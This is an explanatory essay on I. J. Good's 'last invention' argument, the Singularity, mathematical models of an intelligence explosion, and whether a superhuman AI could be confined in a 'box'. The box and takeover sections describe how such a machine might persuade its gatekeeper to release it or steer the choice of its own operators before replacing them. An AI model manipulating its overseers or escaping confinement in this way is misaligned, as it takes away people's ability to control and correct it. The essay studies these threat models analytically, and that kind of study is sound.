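# The Last Invention and the AI Box: Whether a Superhuman Machine Would Take Control and Could Be Confined

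## What does it mean to call a superhuman machine the last invention?

The "last invention" is a name for a machine that outdoes people at every kind of intellectual work. Inventing is intellectual work, so people who had such a machine would not need to invent anything else. The phrase goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that the machine could design better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He said it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it stayed under control.

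Most of the dispute since then has been about the condition. Many writers expect a machine far cleverer than its makers to end up in charge of them. An obvious precaution is to confine the machine to a computer connected only to a screen and keyboard, through which operators ask questions and read the replies. The same writers answer that a clever enough machine would talk an operator into letting it out. Their case is a series of claims about subjects as different as engineering, motives and human weakness, and a reader can accept the early claims and still reject the later ones.

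### Good's passage, clause by clause

Good's paper grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Most of it concerns the brain and how a network of artificial nerve cells might store memory and meaning as the brain does. It discusses the idea of the last invention in a single paragraph near the start.

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must do this in every intellectual activity, so a program that beats every living mathematician but cannot plan a military campaign does not count. It must also far surpass the best person in the world at each activity. The definition doesn't cover what the machine wants, whether it is conscious or whether it has hands. It also compares the machine with one person at a time, so a machine could meet it and still be no match for a large laboratory or a government,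 which matters for the question of who would control whom. The current term, "superintelligence", sets a slightly lower bar because it means an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good inferred that an ultraintelligent machine would be far better at it than any engineer and "could design even better machines". He concluded directly from this that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen. The claim about design skill follows almost directly from the definition, but the explosion also requires that the machine set to work, that somebody supply the materials, that better designs exist, and that finding them not become harder faster than the designers improve. Good discussed only the first of these conditions. He cited a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design its successor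 because it did not want to lose its job, and replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

Good also had an answer for people who saw no reason to start building such machines. B. V. Bowden, another British computing pioneer, had said on television in 1962 that a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since there is an easier and more usual way to make human brains. Good agreed about a machine of ordinary ability, but he thought that if anyone could build one, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent machine. He didn't explain how he arrived at the factor of two. His argument rests on the assumption that the human level is not a special place on the scale of intelligence, so a builder who can reach it can pass it cheaply.

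In the sentence that made the paper famous, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition requires the machine, rather than people, to know how to control it, and to be willing to tell them. But a machine that gives honest instructions for its own restraint is already under a good deal of control, and people would have to judge its honesty while being much less intelligent than it is. The condition therefore depends on the machine already being docile, and Good did not explain how to make it so. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes Good in 1982 on the difficulty of designing an ethical machine when philosophers have not settled ethics. Good did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine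 first and then asking it.

Many people who quote the passage stop before the proviso. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* does so, although its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a nonprofit that exists largely because of worries about control. The philosopher John Gray also ended the quotation at "ever make" in *The human era is ending* (Gray 2023). Omitting the proviso turns a conditional statement into an unconditional promise. Good is partly to blame, because he omitted it himself in the conclusions of the 1965 paper. He wrote there that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century and be the last invention people need make. He did not mention docility, and he was wrong about the date.

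### From survival to extinction

Good began the paper by declaring that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. That claim is bolder than his famous line about the last invention, but people quote it less.

He gave little support for this. He wrote that the machines would create social problems but might also solve them, along with the problems that microbes and men had already made. To estimate the machine's value, he started from an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or about 10¹⁷ pounds. But he admitted that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine would either give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make it redundant.

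That admission is hard to reconcile with the opening sentence. If survival *depends* on the machine, humanity's chance of surviving must be close to zero without it and much higher with it. If the machine must come *early*, the chance of surviving without it must shrink with every year of waiting. Good argued for none of this in the paper. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, who interviewed Good's friends after Good died, looks to Good's life for an explanation. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, he points to the nuclear arms race and to Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre where Good had seen computing machines help defeat a mortal enemy. Those memories might well have led Good to expect a machine to rescue the world again.

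By 1998 Good no longer believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine. The IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award that year and asked him for a biography. He submitted one written in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. His former assistant Leslie Pendleton later found a copy among his papers and gave it to Barrat. In it Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, which he had written during the Cold War, and said he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote that "we are lemmings".

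In the terms used above, Good had come to think that *q* was smaller than *p*, because he expected rival nations not to hold back long enough for anyone to make sure a machine was docile. He did not claim that a docile machine is impossible. The note is good evidence of what he came to suspect, but its only argument is the mention of competition, so it is not evidence about machines.

Good feared such a machine from the start, so Barrat overstates the change when he calls the note a U-turn. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) described a machine costing perhaps 100 million dollars that could design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. The outcome could be Utopia or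 the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He expected no mechanical brain to be of much use until it came near a "critical size", so the world would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many. He recommended work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen that transition and give people time to adapt. Later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers. For forty years he held that the machine might save people or destroy them, but he changed his mind about which to expect.

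### Three things "last" can mean

Good's slogan is easy to repeat partly because "last invention" has three possible meanings, and a writer can switch between them without noticing.

It can mean the last invention that people *need* to make, which is what Good wrote. After it, machines do the inventing and people enjoy the results, though people can still invent for pleasure. Invention speeds up, and Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ultraintelligent machines, on principles he declined to guess. But whether people still need to invent depends on the machine's price as well as its skill. If there is only one machine and it is enormously expensive, its time is scarce, and human inventors stay useful for whatever it isn't available to do. The phrase is therefore true in this sense only if such machines are plentiful as well as brilliant, and Good himself expected the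 first one to cost a fortune.

It can also mean the last invention to which people are *able* to contribute anything. In this sense, knowledge has advanced so far that even someone who badly wants to add to it cannot. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had this in mind in a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, when he said that once machines matched human intelligence, "the creative impetus would not be from us". People who could no longer contribute might still hold power. A king who knows no medicine can still dismiss his doctors, and people might go on governing a civilisation whose science none of them could follow, though they might govern it badly because they could not follow it.

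Finally, a superhuman machine could be the last invention because humans lose control of their future or die. Barrat's title and Good's 1998 note use the phrase in this sense, which can come true without the other two senses. A machine that fell well short of Good's definition might still do irreparable harm if it were very good at the few things that matter for seizing power, and human inventors would have been useful until then. Humans also wouldn't have to go extinct, since they could survive for a long time with no say in what happens.

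Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. If a machine proves theorems no human could prove, that is evidence about who can contribute to mathematics, but we learn very little from it about who will be in charge. Good's proviso separates the pleasant meaning from the terrible one. When writers quote him without it, readers lose the passage's only hint of the terrible meaning.

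### The Singularity

People often discuss all this as "the Singularity", a term Good never used. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or not well-behaved. The function 1/*x* has one at *x* = 0, where it has no value, and its size grows without limit as *x* approaches zero.

The word "singularity" came into this subject through an obituary. The mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote the memorial article for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, an essential singularity is more unpredictable than a singularity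 like that of 1/*z*, where *z* is a complex number and the values go to infinity as *z* nears 0. Near the essential singularity of e^(1/*z*) at *z* = 0, the values come as close as you like to every complex number. Knowing that you are near the point therefore gives you no idea of the value, which makes the term a good description of a future that nobody can forecast.

Von Neumann may not have meant it so exactly. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase of a conversation, and Ulam (1957) told J. Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft of the obituary in haste. The remark is also about technology in general and does not mention intelligent machines. Von Neumann had come much closer to Good's idea in lectures he gave in 1949, which Muehlhauser quotes. He argued that a machine below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than itself, while above that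 level each machine could build a more complex one and the process could become "explosive". In these two records, he does not connect that process with the "singularity" in Ulam's paraphrase.

By his own account, Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He wrote about it in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, comparing the coming change to the centre of a black hole. Ten years later, he presented the version that most people cite at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined the event by its cause, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and named four ways it might come about: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.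 He argued that progress would speed up once such an intelligence drove it, and that old models of the future would have to be discarded. He distinguished this from von Neumann's idea, which he read as concerning ordinary progress that had become very fast, because he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

The Singularity is the point at which superhuman intelligence drives progress and human forecasts stop working. An intelligence explosion is one way to get there, but either could happen without the other. Vinge's biological route needs no machine that designs machines, and an explosion might stop before it produced anything beyond human understanding.

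People who use this idea sometimes overlook that if human forecasts fail beyond that point, so do the forecasts that machines will take over or cure every disease. Muehlhauser quotes Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote in 1974 that the machine might save the human race or make it redundant, and who doubted that a "merely intelligent man" could predict which. Anyone who confidently expects a takeover has to assume that at least one pattern still holds when the others fail, namely that the more intelligent party gets its way. Vinge did assume this. He quoted Good's passage, including its proviso, and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, because such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

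### The box and the argument in steps

Good made control depend on the machine being docile. A cautious engineer would prefer a safeguard that works even if the machine is not docile at all, and the usual candidate is the "box", or confinement, which lets an AI affect the world only through a narrow channel to its operators. The "gatekeeper" is the person who talks to the AI through that channel and has the power to release it. Vinge credits a proposal of this sort to the engineer Eric Drexler, who wanted to surround superhuman devices with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge describes the proposal as Good's machine "with a dose of caution".

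A box with no channel to the outside would be completely secure but useless. The designer has to leave an opening for questions and answers, and widening it makes the machine more helpful but harder to contain. Cade described this problem as early as 1966, in a passage that appears in Muehlhauser's timeline, by imagining a government that takes advice from a superhuman machine. Restricting the information the machine received would make its advice worse, but leaving it unrestricted would in effect surrender the country to the machine's judgment.

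The gatekeeper is the other weak point. Good explained why in 1970, when he considered the suggestion that operators stand ready to cut the power. He pointed out that the machine could recommend who its operators should be, advise that they be paid well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. The machine does all this by giving advice that people follow, without breaking anything.

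The argument for a takeover now has four steps. The first two are Good's, and his proviso belongs between the second and the third, because the argument would stop there if the machine were docile. The last two steps do not depend on the first. If human engineers reached superintelligence slowly, without an intelligence explosion, control and confinement would be just as pressing, although there would be more time to work on them.

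1. *Machines come to improve machines.* Some machine becomes better than its makers at designing machines, its successors are better still, and progress stops waiting for human engineers.
2. *Machines come to far surpass people at nearly all intellectual tasks.* This asks for more than the first step, since the improvements might shrink from one round to the next and level off at a modest height.
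3. *Superior ability brings control.* Turing expected as much in 1951, when he wrote that at some stage the machines would probably take over. For the step to hold, either the machines must have aims that control would serve, or people must hand over their decisions of their own accord.
4. *A box does not prevent this.* Vinge thought confinement impractical in principle. The machine would get out through the same channel that makes it useful, with the gatekeeper's help.

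## Would a machine that can design machines set off an intelligence explosion?

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion followed from little more than his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated Good's argument with explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, thought academics had ignored the argument because it sounded like science fiction.

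### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers sorts machines into three grades. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

- *Equivalence:* there will be AI before long.
- *Extension:* if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
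- *Amplification:* if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, meaning AI far beyond human level, before too long. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his timeline is much looser than that of Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

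All three premises include the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers does not define a defeater as anything that would prevent an explosion, because that would make the argument trivially true. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines might choose not to continue. When he raised this with cadets and staff at West Point, they mostly agreed that the American government would not stop such research, because a foreign power would then succeed first. Good also cited international competition in 1998 when he called people lemmings.

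Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve, AI+ should follow. Programming and learning algorithms usually qualify. Copying a brain neuron by neuron does not, because making the copy more faithful doesn't make it more intelligent. Human reproduction doesn't qualify either. Chalmers gives a reason for this step, which Good had covered with a guess that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent machine.

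### The gap in Good's inference

The explosion depends on the amplification premise. Suppose people build the best machine they can, and it is 10 percent more intelligent than they are. If design skill rises with intelligence, this machine can design a better machine than people can, and therefore one better than itself. Good's reasoning supports this conclusion, but it doesn't establish how much better the next machine will be.

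The gains might shrink, in which case self-improvement could continue forever without an explosion. If the first gain is 10 percent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on, every machine outdoes its designer, but none ever gets more than about 21 percent above the starting point.

Chalmers fills the gap by assuming that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this assumption the proportionality thesis. A 10 percent gain then leads to another 10 percent gain, and intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level at the 49th round. The thesis has to hold for only one kind of machine, and only for enough rounds to reach superintelligence.

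Chalmers's evidence for it is thin. He points out that small differences in human design ability can produce very large differences in what people design. His example is that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But Turing was working in a field where nobody had yet taken the easy ideas. By the thirtieth round, 29 generations of increasingly clever machines would already have searched for them. Chalmers concedes that diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind.

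### Rounds of two years, one year, six months

How fast the rounds follow one another is a separate matter from how much each one adds. Chalmers illustrates it with the "speed explosion", which he credits to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that two years of design work double the speed of computers, and that machines as able as human engineers take over the work. Their first round takes two years and doubles their own speed. They therefore get through the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the round after that takes six months. The total time is

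2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years,

because each round uses up half of whatever time is left. Infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If each round also makes the machines 10 percent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level before the four years are up.

Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics rule out anything infinite, but he thought the example gave some reason to expect that machines would push speed and intelligence towards their physical limits, which probably lie far beyond the human brain. The example becomes absurd long before machines reach those limits, because a faster processor speeds up the designer's thinking but not the factory. After twenty rounds about two minutes remain, and the machines have one minute to design a new processor, manufacture it and start running on it.

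Suppose instead that no round can take less than three months, however fast the designers think, and that each round still doubles their speed.

| Time since the machines took over | Speed if rounds keep halving | Speed if no round is shorter than three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 times |
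| 5 years | – | 512 times |
| 10 years | – | about 540 million times |

The two cases are identical for three years and nine months. After that, the floor keeps each round at three months, so the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + … grows without limit, and only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Growth therefore never reaches infinity, but it is still exponential. Four doublings a year make a 16-fold gain, which most people would call explosive. Under Moore's law, the old rule that computing hardware doubles in power about every two years, the same gain takes eight years.

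### Ord's mathematics of generation time

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord turned this contrast into a general theory in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes the "generation time", and argues that most modellers had left it out.

Economists usually begin with a quantity *A*, some measure of what AI can do, and write an equation for how fast it rises. The simplest is d*A*/d*t* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. The rate of progress is then proportional to the level already reached, so growth is exponential. To allow for increasing or diminishing returns, they replace *A* on the right-hand side with a power of *A*, so that d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*m*. If *m* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If *m* is even slightly above 1, the curve bends up towards a vertical line, called an asymptote, and reaches infinity at a definite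 date. Ord calls this kind of growth singular.

With this family of equations, any growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. Let the rate of progress be any function *f*(*A*). Climbing a small step d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the time needed to climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity is the sum of all those small times:

*t*\* = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to infinity.

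If the sum is finite, there is an asymptote. For *f*(*A*) = *A*², starting at 1, the sum is exactly one unit of time. For *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, it is infinite, even though growth is still faster than any exponential. This second equation could apply if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of their number of colleagues. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who is closely associated with the Singularity, preferred this equation because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

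On its own this would be a curiosity, because few functions fall in the gap between *A* and *A*^1.001. The gap widens once Ord drops the assumption that every improvement feeds back into the process at once. AI developers improve their systems in steps. He compares the process to a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker, where the howl rises in a staircase with steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the room. For AI he writes

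*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ),

which means that each generation equals the last one plus whatever the last one was able to add. He also gives each round its own duration, *T*ₙ. An asymptote then requires two things:

1. The durations *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite time.
2. The gains add up to something infinite.

Doing very well on one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their times add up to infinity, although slowly, so there is no asymptote however large the gains are. Shortening the *n*th round very slightly, from 1/*n* to 1/*n*^1.01 years, makes the total finite. Even tiny, shrinking gains are then enough for an asymptote, provided they still add up to infinity.

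Growth can also be faster than exponential if the generation time is fixed and the gains grow. If every round takes three months and each machine *squares* the ability of the one before it, starting from 2, then *A* rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 by the end of the first year, and to about 10⁷⁷ by the end of the second. But *A* is still finite at every date. Ord thinks that if the gains grow quickly enough, growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote should be the default expectation, because nobody is likely to bring the generation time of the whole process close to zero. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but the benefit soon runs out if the model itself stays the same. A better training method takes months to produce a benefit, and a new way of making chips can take decades.

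Ord therefore sketches an explosion in stages. Progress starts out exponential, at the pace of human researchers. As machines take over more of the work, the generation time falls, and growth is faster than exponential for as long as it keeps falling. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally it levels off.

Measurements over a few months or years cannot settle whether AI progress is heading for a vertical asymptote, because that depends on the whole future course of the process. Suppose some measure of AI, *A*, grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. The usual equations would suggest that an asymptote was coming, but if the pattern continued, *A* would grow roughly as e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, and would never reach one. Ord doesn't find this reassuring, because even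 if machines only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

### Do good ideas run out?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the growth rates that an intelligence explosion would require. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, and even that intelligence is a single quantity. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty years. Proponents usually predict much faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims of such rapid growth need very strong evidence, not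 just a few suggestive considerations.

He adds that rapid growth usually stops. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the growth of the world's population. The curve matched past growth well and reached infinity in 2026. But growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad expects AI progress to slow mainly because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the fish near the surface are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the American regulator in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Similarly, engineers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 by adding ever more people and money as the productivity of semiconductor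 research fell eighteenfold.

The Moore's law example also provides the best reply to Thorstad. The number of researchers rose fast enough to make up for the loss, and chips kept improving exponentially. The extra researchers had to be recruited because better chips don't produce semiconductor engineers, whereas better AI does add to the research workforce if AI systems are doing the research. An intelligence explosion then depends on whether that workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

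Economists have an equation for this race, which Ord and others apply to AI:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ*A*^(1−β).

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ measures how much a larger workforce helps, and it falls below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *A* is the efficiency of the software, doubling it lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* gives a total exponent of 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the ratio *r* = λ/β exceeds 1.

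The best-known attempt to put numbers into the equation appears in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a warning published by Chan, Winter and colleagues on 28 September 2026. They use estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who compared the number of people publishing in three areas of AI with the progress each area made. The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9. Using averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then AI would be progressing more than ten times as fast as today, making a year's worth of present progress in about five weeks.

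These estimates are less certain than the headlines suggested. Two of the three 90 percent intervals for *r* start well below 1, at 0.73 and 0.38, and the third starts above it, at 1.07. The estimate of λ, 1.40, is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. A likely explanation is that computing power was growing at the same time and some of its effect was attributed to the researchers. Chan and colleagues list this among the reasons *r* could be too high, but they also list biases in the other direction, since most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, *r* would fall just below 1 and the acceleration would disappear, although λ and β were estimated from the same data and a better estimate would probably change both.

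Ord's work points to a further problem. If the doubling times in this calculation kept shrinking by the same proportion, infinitely many doublings would be complete in about 19 months, putting a vertical asymptote just two months after the headline result. The last few doublings look much less credible than the first few. The tenth would have to take about twelve days, while the main training run for a leading model can take three months or more. That would be possible only if each new model brought several doublings at once, or if developers found most of their gains without retraining. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that equations of this type fail in the limit, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast.

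Neither side has shown whether an intelligence explosion would happen. Thorstad is right that it doesn't follow from Good's definition and that returns have diminished in every field he cites. But his examples don't rule one out, because an explosion could still happen if the number of researchers rose fast enough to offset falling research productivity.

### Chips, experiments and waiting

Diminishing returns would slow even a laboratory with unlimited equipment. Real laboratories also run short of computers, data and time, and Thorstad gives these bottlenecks as one reason to doubt an intelligence explosion.

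Research labour would be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, a token being a word or part of a word. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that AI systems become as good as experts without costing more to run. But these researchers would need to test their ideas on the same computers, so they would spend much of their time waiting.

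The length of the queue depends on how large the experiments must be. If researchers can learn what works in a huge model by testing small ones, the existing chips will support many experiments. If tests must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, but some methods that help a lot in large models do little in small ones, so small tests would miss them.

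Some tasks may also resist automation. If people still had to do 5 percent of the work at human speed, making the other 95 percent instantaneous would make the whole only twenty times faster. This limit rises as the human share shrinks, which is why the pace of automation matters so much. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, the economists Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research fields that feed into one another, as better software helps chip designers and better chips help programmers. In their model, automation can offset diminishing returns under certain conditions, both through these links and through the extra output that pays for more research. Chan and colleagues say nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

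Chalmers's argument is hard to test because of how he treats shortages. He counts resource limits among the possible defeaters, but admits that it can be unclear whether a shortage stops a machine from using an ability or means that the machine never had it. If a lack of chips counts as a defeater, his premises could all be true even if no explosion ever happened.

An intelligence explosion might stop before it reached the limits of intelligence itself, though writers often assume it would not. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do and the information available for training. Good's conclusion that human intelligence would be "left far behind" holds only if all of these ceilings are far above the human level.

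### Is intelligence one quantity?

All of this treats intelligence as a quantity, but nobody has an agreed unit for it, and the choice of unit can decide whether its growth counts as an explosion. Chess programs, for example, have gained Elo rating points at a roughly steady rate. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a given opponent. Chalmers accepted that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one. He replied that the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence.

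Whether growth counts as faster than exponential depends on the scale, because taking logarithms can turn it into growth that isn't. Ord argues that an asymptote remains after this change, because when a number goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But an asymptote can be harmless. If an AI system makes fewer and fewer mistakes on some set of tasks, the average time between mistakes goes to infinity on the day its accuracy reaches 100 percent, yet the system may be no better at anything else.

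In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter pressed Chalmers on what it would mean for intelligence to explode. He separated speed from intelligence. If a simulated society and everything around it ran twice as fast, its members would notice nothing, and an outside observer would see the same thoughts occur sooner. Hutter thinks intelligence can be defined, and he and Shane Legg had proposed a measure that scores an agent on how well it pursues goals across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. Intelligence defined this way has a maximum, which it can approach, so it cannot grow to infinity.

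A ceiling on intelligence is a problem for the argument only if "explosion" is taken literally. Chalmers replied to Hutter's article and 25 other commentaries in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), where he uses "explosion" to mean a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level. That could still happen if the ceiling is high enough. Chalmers later wrote, on a web page listing his papers on AI and computation, that he thinks the argument "holds up pretty well".

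Chalmers had also shown in 2010 that the argument can work without a notion of general intelligence. It can start from one ability that can improve itself, such as programming, since a better machine programmer can write a still better one. If an ability people care about, such as science or warfare, increases along with the first, both explode. This version avoids the problem of defining intelligence, but someone has to establish the link separately for each ability. Chalmers thought the link more plausible for science than for happiness. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about data. An AI system can test a change to a program in moments and learn from the result, whereas a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow. An explosion in programming could therefore leave machines far ahead of people in mathematics and software but only modestly ahead in medicine or politics. Such machines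 would fall short of Good's, which has to excel at everything.

### Who expects an explosion now

For decades the idea was discussed mostly outside universities and large companies. The warning of September 2026 has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to the news report *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). Days later Hinton wrote on X that the idea was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to think an explosion might happen soon, as Dong Jing (2026) reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

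The authors claim less than Good did. They think AI systems will probably do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, and that an explosion could follow. They judged that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to set one off but were likely getting close. Some of them work for companies that profit when people believe AI is about to become very powerful, which is a reason to check their numbers, though Hinton, Bengio and most of the others hold university or nonprofit posts.

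Other informed people expect less. Thorstad thinks it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, take a position in between. They predict a significant extra acceleration around the time AI overtakes the best human scientists and engineers, but say that guesswork strongly affects their results. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that observers of the same laboratories disagree. Some see the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see programmers adopting a better tool, as accountants did when they moved from paper to spreadsheets.

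A few companies hold much of the evidence that could narrow the disagreement. Ord proposes that the leading laboratories report their generation times. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, because outsiders cannot estimate *r* very accurately without those figures.

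## Are machines already taking over invention from people?

By December 2026, AI systems had answered mathematical questions that people had worked on for decades, in one case for 167 years. Such discoveries are separate from Good's feedback loop, in which machines speed up the making of better machines. A model could prove many famous theorems without helping its developers build its successor any faster. The evidence on discovery is also much clearer than the evidence on AI research, because anyone with enough computing power can check a formal proof, while AI companies publish little about how fast they improve their own models.

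### 372 problems, mostly from a single prompt

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. It had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

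On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, by OpenAI, puts the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which costs 200 dollars a month. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one AI agent, a system that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. A person edited one of the manuscripts to make it easier to read.

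Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a sign error, which ruined an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Many of the remaining papers came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the papers without a Lean version could have problems. The small number of withdrawals, three out of 722, reflects only the errors that people found on the first day.

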